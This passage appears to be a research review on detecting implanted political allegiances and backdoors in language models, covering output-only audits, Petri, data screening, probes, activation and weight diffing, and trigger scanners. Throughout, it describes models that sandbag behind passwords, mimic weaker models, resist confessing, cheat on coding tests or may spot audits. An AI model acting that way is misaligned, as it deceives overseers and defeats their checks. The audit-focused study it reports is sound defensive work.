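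Reading activations on ordinary prompts doesn't solve the problem of a missing activation condition. Access to gradients may solve it, because the evaluator can start with a suspected outcome, such as praise for the governor, and work backwards to inputs that make it more likely. In principle, 200 such searches, one for each principal, could replace the sweep of 100,000 pairs. In practice, this is difficult with text because gradients show the effect of small numerical changes, while an evaluator can only swap one whole token for another. Evaluators who can alter activations can avoid this problem by searching among the model's internal numbers, which vary smoothly, though they may find a state that no real prompt would produce.

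Access to internals can also help estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that two approaches did better than random sampling: searching for inputs that lead to the rare output, and extrapolating from the model's internal numbers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates chances between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking a rare event into more likely stages. For instance, nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each make one in a billion. So far these methods work on very small models, with one to four layers in the second paper, and estimate how often the model ranks one chosen token highest. The evaluator also has to specify which inputs to consider, so a list that left out the committee would still give a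 misleading answer.

A government that has bought the model can use its own conversations with it as a better source of inputs. Srivastava calculates how many conversations an evaluator needs when using a probe, which is a test applied to the model's internals. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when the condition is present and when it is absent, about 62,000 real conversations are enough to estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Unlike the number of random prompts, this figure does not grow as the condition becomes rarer in tests. However, this method requires someone to first build a probe for a condition that nobody has identified.

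An evaluator with the full weights has the evidence of any implanted allegiance, even one that nobody has activated, but may be unable to interpret it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to scale a thorough analysis of a model's workings to large systems. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that, in theory, some hidden behaviours could escape even an auditor who has the complete weights. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, though the proofs concern mathematical functions much simpler than a language model.

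With a reference checkpoint, an evaluator can measure how a model has changed. The simplest comparison uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights that will almost certainly change if any weight does. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed records of each checkpoint and regular checks that the model in service matches the approved one. This would address Charnock and colleagues' concern that a model may change a good deal between the start of a 20-day evaluation and its release. However, an evaluator can't tell from a hash why the weights changed, and every legitimate update produces a new hash. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where the weights changed and by how much. Running both versions on the same prompts shows how their behaviour differs.

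All of this depends on having a reference from before the tampering. If somebody poisoned the data at the start of training, every available checkpoint may have the allegiance, and a comparison could miss it.

### Can an audit rely on prompts alone?

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than prompting the model. Prompts can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule out failures unless the auditor makes further assumptions. The result also depends on which inputs the auditor tries, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors who can see inside a model have stronger ways to search for failures and can look for evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have training data and documentation, partly so that they can investigate poisoning.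 Banerjee and Aarne also conclude that prompting alone is insufficient when auditing for backdoors and secret loyalties, but they cite Casper and colleagues in support, so the two papers are not independent.

Cen and Alur make the best case for relying mainly on prompts in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They argue that the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, whereas an answer to a prompt is evidence about the particular system under audit. Black-box tests are also cheap, work on any architecture and reveal few trade secrets, so a regulator can apply one standard test to every company and repeat it often. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, and that full access to the development process is often unnecessary. They accept that prompts are not always enough and cannot establish what a developer intended.

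Much of this is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument. The point about attribution is a reason not to rely on training data or code alone, but it doesn't apply to the weights, which belong to the particular model being evaluated. Cen and Alur's main example is also an easier problem than finding an allegiance. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and an auditor comparing how often a tool selects men and women knows what to measure and which applications to submit. Someone looking for an allegiance may know neither the principal nor the condition. Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, but that isn't true if the model behaves differently in tests.

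One useful suggestion for this search is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test, with the presumption and the acceptable error rates fixed in advance. If evaluators presume that a model is clean, meaning that it has no implanted allegiance, 100,000 uneventful conversations give them no reason to change their minds, but the same conversations do very little to help a developer who has to demonstrate that the model is clean. A government might reasonably presume that a model that drafts press releases is clean, but require the developer to demonstrate it for one that writes intelligence assessments.

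An evaluator who finds an unusual pattern in a model's activations would still need black-box tests, because the pattern could have an innocent explanation. The evaluator would want to find a prompt that triggers the pattern and see whether the deployed model then favours the governor.

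## Experiments in which auditors saw only outputs

In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger published the most direct test so far of whether auditors can find an implanted allegiance from a model's outputs alone. The test used versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, that show loyalty to a politician only with users who hold extreme views. The main models have 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. At every size, the allegiance appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it should. It appeared in at most 5 of 200 conversations where the activation condition was absent and at most 1 of 100 where the user supported a different politician, so ordinary users would be unlikely to notice it.

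### Fixed prompts and five levels of knowledge

The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge. At the first, they knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, they knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty. At the third, they also knew the activation condition. At the fourth, they knew the principal's name but not the activation condition, and at the fifth, they knew both.

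Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques at every level, using fixed, handwritten prompts, which they call static. The simplest was to ask the model whom it served. In two others, the auditor wrote the opening of the model's answer, or of its private notes, and let the model continue. The fourth dropped the chat format and had the model continue a text about an assistant with a secret loyalty. In the fifth, the model wrote the user's messages as well as its own, and so questioned itself. Each technique had ten prompts, each run three times, giving 30 completions for every combination of technique, model and level. The table combines the results for the three main models.

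| What the auditor knows | Detections in 450 completions | Highest rate for one technique on one model | Loyal behaviour in automated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0% | None |
| 2. The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0 | 0% | None |
| 3. Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0 | 0% | None |
| 4. Level 2, plus the principal | 21 | 17% | Rare |
| 5. Both the principal and the condition | 52 | 33% | 40% to 50% of audits |

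Knowing the activation condition made no difference to auditors who didn't know the principal. When auditors knew the principal's name, the best result was 5 detections in 30 completions, from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly. The ranking of the techniques is not reliable. In an earlier write-up of the project, with ten completions per combination, Lamerton and Roger found that direct questions never worked, and that letting the model write the user's messages worked on more models than any other technique.

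An answer counted as a detection only if it revealed the politician, the condition and the behaviour together. This strictness was justified, because models under pressure often invent secret objectives, and 35 of the 106 answers that a grading model flagged were false alarms. But an answer that named the right politician and the wrong condition would have counted as a failure, even though a real investigator would have found it very useful. The standard was also easier to meet at the higher levels, where the auditor's own prompt could supply part of the answer.

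### Automated audits with Petri

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model to investigate another, so it can follow up on an odd reply, which fixed prompts can't do. An auditor model reads a short instruction, invents a scenario, and plays the user and any software that the target model tries to operate. A judge model then reads the conversation and scores it for traits such as deception. In its first trial, *Petri* used 111 of these instructions to draw a broad range of misbehaviour from 14 frontier models. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI has used it too.

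Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level, and they read the conversations as well as collecting the judges' scores. At the first four levels, the scores for the altered models were largely indistinguishable from those for the originals. At the fifth level, the main models behaved loyally in 8 to 10 of their 20 audits. This was weak evidence of tampering, because the unaltered 1.5-billion-weight model seemed loyal in 14 of 20 and looked more suspicious than the altered version of the same size.

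This is because the auditor was told at this level to play angry, disillusioned supporters who would do anything to help the politician. A model with the allegiance helps such people, but a weak model that goes along with most requests will help them too, and will look loyal to whichever politician the auditor mentions. Lamerton and Roger also suspect that their training made the altered models more cautious than the originals in other situations, which would narrow the gap further or reverse it.

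A better control is to repeat the audit with a different politician's name. Lamerton and Roger did this with four other politicians in the fifth-level audits of the 7-billion-weight model, and three of the four Petri scores were clearly higher for the real principal. With fixed prompts, the detection rate was 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others, from 50 completions each. But the same comparison with Petri at the fourth level, without the activation condition, showed no meaningful difference. An auditor can use this method to confirm a detailed suspicion, but needs another way to form one.

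How much an auditor model is told also matters for more ordinary faults. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with two recent auditor models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, to look for three faults in coding agents, including cheating on impossible programming tasks. When the auditor could read records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark, the average cheating score rose in every pairing of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the increase remained when the auditor saw only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the score in some pairings, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3. A low Petri score may therefore reflect the auditor's instructions more than the target itself.

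Slater and colleagues also lost data because some of their requests to GPT-5.6 Sol triggered its cybersecurity safeguards. The same could happen to a government that asks a commercial model to impersonate a violent extremist. The government might need a version of the auditor model without safeguards more than it needs such a version of the target model.

The target may also recognise the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes more realistic scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together these reduced signs of recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%, measured by whether a model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. However, the new scenarios contained so much mundane detail that some targets overlooked the opportunities to misbehave. According to Anthropic, Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, has an add-on that can run a test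 with the target's real system prompt and surrounding software. Test recognition matters for allegiances because Lamerton and Roger's activation condition includes evidence that the situation is real. A model that is good at spotting tests could apply such a condition much more selectively than theirs did.

### An agent that found a conditional behaviour

Some output-only audits have done better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An investigating agent run by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to identify the hidden behaviour in each version. The agent made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

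With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate rose to 58.0% when it could also have a second model write up to 100 varied openings at a time, which the target then continued without any chat format. No tool that read the target's activations did as well. Giving the agent Petri conversations lowered its success rate slightly, to 30.9%. Agents that read summaries of these conversations asked far fewer questions of their own, and Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage.

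These figures are averages over 14 behaviours. Most have nothing to do with loyalty, and some, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Ten guesses is also a generous allowance. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained that group on examples of the behaviour and then penalised confessions. They found that most models trained on examples didn't confess reliably even before the penalties. Lamerton and Roger's models also learned from examples, so they may have failed to confess under questioning partly because they couldn't describe what they do.

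One of the 14 behaviours is structured much like a narrow allegiance. The target model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everybody else normally, much like the earlier imaginary model that praises the governor's budget to committee members. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. But when it could have the target write the user's side of many conversations, the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different laboratories and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

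This is the most encouraging result for output-only audits, because nobody had to guess the activation condition. Lamerton and Roger tried a similar technique and found nothing until they knew the principal. But their auditors had ten fixed prompts, while this agent could generate a hundred conversations at once and pursue whatever looked odd. Also, neither of the two versions on which the agent succeeded was from the hardest group. An evaluator copying the method would need to control the raw text that the model receives. This is still black-box access, but standard chat interfaces don't offer it, so the evaluator would have to ask the developer for it.

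### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data than examining the model. They mixed the conversations that teach the allegiance into ordinary chat data at three levels of dilution, and models trained on these mixes still behaved loyally in 55% to 65% of the conversations where they were meant to. They took 100 random conversations from each mix and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate, from 1 to 5, how concerning each one was as training data.

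| Share of poisoned conversations | Rated 5 out of 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The apparent decline could be chance, because the counts are so small. Five out of seven is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 92%, and one out of three with a rate between 6% and 79%. Some decline is still likely, because diluting the poisoned data leaves fewer real finds among a similar number of false alarms. The monitor also missed many poisoned conversations, giving its top rating to five when a random hundred from the first mix should contain about 12.

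Lamerton and Roger argue that finding even one conversation in which an assistant gives operational advice on political violence should set off a full investigation, because such a conversation has no innocent explanation in this kind of data. Their argument depends on the examples being so blatant. If the allegiance were to a governor and the poisoned examples were slightly flattering budget notes, a reviewer could read hundreds without concern. The poisoned examples were also only mildly diluted. With 250 poisoned documents in a collection of a million, a random hundred would usually contain none, so the monitor would have to read nearly everything.

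Even reading all the training data might not be enough. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which models picked up traits from innocuous-seeming data, or acquired backdoors from individually harmless examples. One of these papers, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, February 2026), concludes that data-level defences are insufficient. Lamerton and Roger did not test their monitor on that kind of poisoned data. Screening also requires the training data, which American and British government testers are not known to have received.

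### How far the failures carry over to frontier models

The allegiance would probably be harder to hide from a determined government than this small number of completions suggests. Zero detections in 30 completions is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 11%. Combining all 450 completions at one level lowers that limit to below 1%, but they came from only 50 prompts, so the result mostly shows that those prompts don't reveal the allegiance. A government could write thousands of prompts, but it would still need one that created the right circumstances, and repeating unsuitable ones wouldn't help.

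Detection may also look harder than it is because the allegiances activated weakly outside the original test conversations. At the fifth level, Petri sometimes created the right circumstances but the model didn't act on its allegiance, and this counted against the audit. Activation was weaker still in the three models trained on diluted data. Two never behaved loyally under Petri, and the third did so in 3 of 20 audits at the fifth level. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could make an allegiance work more consistently, and conclude that the real threat is more serious than their results suggest. However, a more consistent allegiance would also be easier to catch for an auditor who already knew what to look for.

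The choice of allegiance makes detection harder in some ways and easier in others. An allegiance that shows only under a narrow condition gives an auditor few chances to see it, whereas a broad one would appear in far more conversations. But encouragement to commit violence is unmistakable once it appears, while a broad allegiance might consist of small omissions that no single conversation reveals. A model with enough judgement to pursue a broad allegiance might also recognise an audit and behave well until it ended.

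The effect of model size is the least clear. At the fifth level, the largest model revealed its loyalty most often, in 25 of 150 completions with fixed prompts, compared with 7 for the smallest. Lamerton and Roger suggest that a more capable model may generalise its loyalty better and so be easier to detect. But size alone doesn't seem to ensure detection. Anthropic reproduced another hidden objective, a tendency to please the automated graders used in training, in a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, and simple black-box methods failed to uncover it. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that its pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly. However, overt sabotage gives auditors much more to notice than behaviour that appears only with one kind of user, and Anthropic's audits can also draw on a model's internals.

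Auditing agents have improved quickly, so results from early 2026 may understate what output-only audits can now do. Slater and colleagues' experiments suggest that a newer agent still depends heavily on what it is told, but the experiments did not involve allegiances. Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon*, a weekend event in July 2026, included a track on detection and auditing. No one has publicly reported repeating Lamerton and Roger's audits with a stronger agent.

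## Experiments with fine-tuning, activations and weights

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to test how much access matters in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward. Its training data included invented research claiming that these graders had odd tastes, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Four teams who did not know this then examined the model. Three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. The first three teams found the objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, and the fourth did not.

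This fits the idea that deep access helps, but one game with four teams is weak evidence. If access made no difference and one team had to fail, there was a one-in-four chance of it being the team with prompts. The successful teams had both weights and data, so we can't tell from the game which of the two they needed. The data were also unusually revealing because they included the invented research, which explicitly described the graders' tastes. Someone implanting an allegiance would be unlikely to leave such a description behind.

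Some of the successful work relied on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a model's activations *a* as a sum of a few "features", a ≈ Σ f_i v_i, where each v_i is a fixed direction and most of the f_i are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that make its f_i large, so one feature might represent budgets and another flattery. According to Lamerton and Roger, this technique can recover the hidden objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Access to the weights may therefore be enough to find the objective without the training data, at least for this model.

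### The British sandbagging game

UK AISI ran a harder game with researchers from Anthropic and the non-profit FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch a model that sandbags, meaning that it does worse on a test than it could. Such a model resembles one with a narrow allegiance, since both change their behaviour under a condition that the evaluator doesn't know.

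A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar, a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, imitated a much weaker one with 8 billion unless the prompt began with a password. Oak held back only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its software tools was indented with the usual four spaces instead of two. The other three did not sandbag but were unusual in other ways. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, and Yew was the weak 8-billion-weight model padded with layers that did nothing.

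The blue team had to identify which of the five models were sandbagging. It had the weights of all five and a trusted copy of the weak model for comparison. But the rules forbade it to work out which models the red team had started from, so it had no reference checkpoint for any of the five.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly, where coin flips would average two and a half. It flagged all three models that were not sandbagging and missed Cedar, which was, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, although Yew was the same model as the team's trusted reference. The team had expected an apparently larger model to do better, so it mistook ordinary errors for deliberate ones.

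Most of these errors came from relying on outputs. Cedar had learned to match the weak model's probabilities for each next token, so it made the mistakes that an honest weak model would make. Prompts meant to elicit better performance raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging more than they raised Cedar's. In an easier trial game, output-only methods had caught one of two sandbagging models and raised some suspicion of the other, with no false accusations. They stopped working once the red team tried to defeat them.

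The blue team also tested activations for signs of dishonesty, using the probes described below. Cedar's scores were high on many tasks, and trusting these results would have improved the team's verdicts. The team distrusted them because double negatives set off the probes in both Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped, and because Maple's scores looked high too. After the game, Maple's scores turned out to look high only because they had been compared with too narrow a sample of ordinary chat.

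In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. For a given task, it repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving the task, then tested the suspect again. A model that lacks an ability should gain little from one example, but a model that is hiding the ability may start to use it. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team correctly accused it. The team also correctly cleared Maple, but it wrongly dropped its suspicion of Oak and still wrongly accused Baobab and Yew, so two of its five verdicts were correct.

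Lack of time was part of the problem. The blue team did not train Oak on the hacking exercises during the game. When the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The two phases together took a team of four about seven and a half working days. But more time would not have removed every false alarm, because training on a single example also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the trusted model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by the same amount. Taylor and colleagues concluded that training is better at removing sandbagging than at showing which models were sandbagging.

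The method is poorly suited to allegiances. A hacking exercise has a right answer that evaluators can demonstrate. A model loyal to the governor already writes fair budget notes for most readers, so training it on one more would teach it little. Evaluators would have to train it in the circumstances where it is unfair, and they don't know what those are. The two sandbaggers illustrate this. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, because Cedar held back almost everywhere. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score.

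### When prompts did better than internal tools

In Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench experiments, the investigating agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with its best prompting tool and in a smaller share with each of the five tools that used the target model's internals.

One internal tool listed sparse-autoencoder features. Another, the logit lens, converted activations from a late-middle layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the model's last. A third used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The last two used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the target's activations while it writes, to push it towards honesty or confession.

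The value of these tools depended on how the target had learned its behaviour. The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% with targets that had read documents describing the behaviour and then had relatively mild training against confessing. They made almost no difference with targets that had learned from example conversations, which is how Lamerton and Roger's loyal models learned. They lowered the rate by three or four percentage points with targets that had stronger training against confessing. Steering towards honesty was the least useful tool, lowering the overall rate to 22.3% from 35.5% with chat alone. Steered targets often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

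Internal tools did help in some cases. One target was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse-autoencoder features about AI governance, which led it to ask the right questions, and in 14 with the activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

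This result may reflect the limits of the agent and its tools rather than a general advantage of prompts. The agent's small model often failed to use the evidence it had. For example, when the features of a model that cheated on programming tests pointed to competitive programming, the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Three of the tools recorded activations on only 50 general questions, such as what the model's goal was, which may not have triggered the behaviour being sought. No internal tool helped the agent find the model that flattered only Anthropic researchers. None of the five tools compared the target with the model it came from, which is the approach that has done best elsewhere.

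AuditBench also tests internal methods on a model with a kind of allegiance, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The model shows this preference in policy discussions generally, with no narrow activation condition. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on this behaviour and five others, so the tools probably do better on it than they would on an unfamiliar allegiance.

### Reading activations with a linear probe

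A linear probe tests whether activations contain a particular kind of information. The evaluator collects activations from one layer for two sets of prompts, for instance honest and dishonest statements, and averages each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, d. A new prompt with activations h gets the score d · h, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a warning.

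Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for dishonest statements and (1, 1) for honest ones. Subtracting the honest average from the dishonest one gives the direction (2, 0). Along this direction the averages score 6 and 2, so a threshold halfway between them is 4. A new prompt with activations (2.8, 5) scores 5.6 and raises a warning, while one with (0.9, 5) scores 1.8 and does not. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average was the same for both sets of statements.

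In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested probes on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. They built a useful probe from general pairs of contrasting statements that contained no information about the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the result as an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen prompt on which the model is about to misbehave scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time.

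That is less reassuring when the behaviour is rare. If an allegiance shows in one conversation in a million, and 1% of ordinary conversations score above the threshold, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. This kind of probe also works only if the prompt contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to examining one before purchase, when nobody may have used the trigger yet.

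The general contrast pairs were less reliable on other models in later work. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a model that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Probes built from contrasting sentences, such as instructions to say something cheerful or to curse, separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. A standard method for finding patterns in unlabelled activations separated prompts with and without the trigger when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it included ten. An evaluator looking for an unknown allegiance may have no triggered prompts.

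Probes and similar tools detect triggered prompts very well when the researcher already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Sparse-autoencoder features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Removing certain other features stopped the switch, and adding some of them caused it without the trigger. An evaluator who finds a feature that responds to budget committee members would therefore need permission to alter activations as well as read them, in order to test whether changing the feature changes the budget note.

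### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 random texts. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the texts:

δ_j = average of [h_tuned,j(x) − h_original,j(x)],

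where x is a text and j is the position of a token. They did this for the first five tokens only. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so on average one might expect the difference to contain little of interest.

They read the difference, δ, in two ways. First, they inserted it into an unrelated prompt and checked which words the model then assigned high probability. Second, they steered the fine-tuned model by adding a large multiple of δ to its activations while it answered an everyday request, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had taught it. When steered this way, a model trained on documents about false cake-baking advice began writing about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

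An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned, such as false facts, risky financial advice or a preference for cats. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. The agent received these readings and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models and most of the details for 30%. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no readings identified at least the broad subject for 39% and most of the details for 1%. With the readings and no prompts, the agent still identified at least the broad subject for 82%.

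A government evaluator might be able to use an old checkpoint for comparison, provided that it predates the tampering. In tests on five false facts in each of two model families, the researchers compared the altered chat model with the raw model from before any chat training. The agent did about as well as it did with the version from immediately before the tampering.

But the traces were strong largely because the training data all concerned one subject. Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated web text into 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding just 4,000 unrelated texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent's average score was higher than the score for getting the subject roughly right. These tests used three small models, and in one of them the mixing also weakened the belief in the false facts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects,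 left few or no readable traces.

This is discouraging for anyone searching for an implanted allegiance. The allegiance Lamerton and Roger implanted survived when poisoned conversations made up only about 3% of the training mix. Even their main models were also trained on ordinary chat data to keep their everyday behaviour unchanged. There is no public record of anyone trying this comparison, or any other internal method, on those models. The mixing results suggest the comparison might find very little.

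Zhong and Raghunathan compare weights instead of activations. For each of two matrices in every layer, they subtract the original from the fine-tuned version to get ΔW. They then use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to write the difference as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

Each u_i is a direction in which the change pushes the layer's output, and σ_i is the size of the push. The method keeps the 20 directions with the largest σ_i from each matrix, or 40 per layer. While people use the model, software records how closely the activations line up with each direction. It flags any conversation in which this measure falls outside the range seen so far, then widens the range to include the new value.

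False alarms become rarer as the software sees more conversations. After n ordinary conversations, the chance that the latest one set a new high or low in a given direction is about 2/n. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so about 256,000 conversations guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1%, though it may fall that low much sooner. In nine experiments with backdoored models, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations the first time, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

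This may suit an agency that uses a model every day, but it could miss the loyal behaviour if the activation condition is common there. Suppose the behaviour activates for members of the budget committee, and half the agency's staff sit on it. If the agency set the normal range using its own conversations, the software would treat the loyal behaviour as normal. It would be better to use conversations from elsewhere. The agency would also need the weights of both the original and altered models, because when Zhong and Raghunathan used only the altered model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

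Evaluators can also use the same directions to audit a model before deployment. In commercial open-weight models, Zhong and Raghunathan found training priorities that they believe nobody had documented, including mathematical problems, Chinese ideological content and instructions for an image generator. They did not know in advance what to look for. In a search for implanted allegiances, a direction associated with one politician would be a good lead.

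### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

If the activation condition is a fixed phrase, an evaluator may be able to recover the phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does this without a reference checkpoint or knowledge of what the backdoor does. The scanner relies on three regularities that Microsoft found in backdoored models.

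The scanner first prompts the model with only the markers that normally open a turn in a chat. A backdoored model tends to respond with memorised fragments of the examples that taught it the backdoor, often including the trigger. The scanner collects many such fragments and selects the phrases that stand out. It then inserts each phrase into ordinary prompts and measures two effects. A real trigger tends to make the output much more predictable, because the model gives its fixed response whatever the user asked. It also disturbs attention, the mechanism by which a layer takes in information from earlier tokens, so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner combines these measurements into a ranked list of suspected triggers.

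The third regularity makes the search easier. Part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the phrase exactly. The method runs the model without training it or computing gradients, so it needs fairly little compute. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and the true rate could be as high as about 21%. On a harder task, where the trigger makes the model write insecure code and the response varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

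This method would be poorly suited to finding most allegiances. Microsoft says that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it needs the model's files. An allegiance activated by the user's job or opinions has no trigger phrase to recover, and slanted advice has no fixed wording. The memorisation step could still help, because a leaked training conversation might name the principal, but the model may not have memorised those conversations. Researchers at the University of Bonn found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor of their own that activated on a kind of request rather than a set phrase.

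### Searching without the developer's checkpoint

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) present a method for evaluators who can read a model's activations but have no trusted earlier version. The researchers build a substitute from a public model that they assume to be clean. They record the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and fine-tune the public model until its activations match. The substitute learns how the suspect model handles everyday requests but not the hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts don't trigger it.

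They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject, and rank the groups by how far the two models' activations differ. A large difference suggests the suspect is doing something its everyday behaviour doesn't explain. The evaluator investigates the top-ranked subjects by hand.

Prompts close to the activation condition also stand out. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. None of the 518 groups of prompts matched that condition exactly, but the group about Harry Potter ranked first, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series also scored unusually high. An evaluator could have worked out the condition from those two clues.

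Another of their models favoured redistribution, but only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Of the models on which anyone has publicly tested an internal method, this one comes closest to having a narrow political allegiance. Its slant favours an idea rather than a person or group, so it isn't an allegiance, but the condition that triggers it is very like membership of the budget committee.

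Haselhorst and colleagues score each ranking from 0 to 1, giving higher scores for putting the most relevant subjects at the top. The top ten for this model scored about 0.32, compared with an average of 0.02 for a random order. That is a real signal, but weaker than for the other three backdoors they built. Prompts that met the full condition also stood out less clearly from near misses than in any other backdoored model they tested. The method did even worse on suspected political censorship in two Chinese models. For DeepSeek's model, no relevant subject reached the top ten.

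If nearby prompts also reveal an allegiance, a search could take far less testing. For a list of 200 principals and 500 conditions, an evaluator could prepare a group of ten prompts for each entry, or 7,000 prompts, instead of holding two million conversations. This approach is untested, and Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately placed a few of their 518 groups close to the conditions, so their results depend partly on having the right subjects on the list. The approach would not help with a meaningless password, which has no related subjects, and Microsoft's scanner is better suited to that case.

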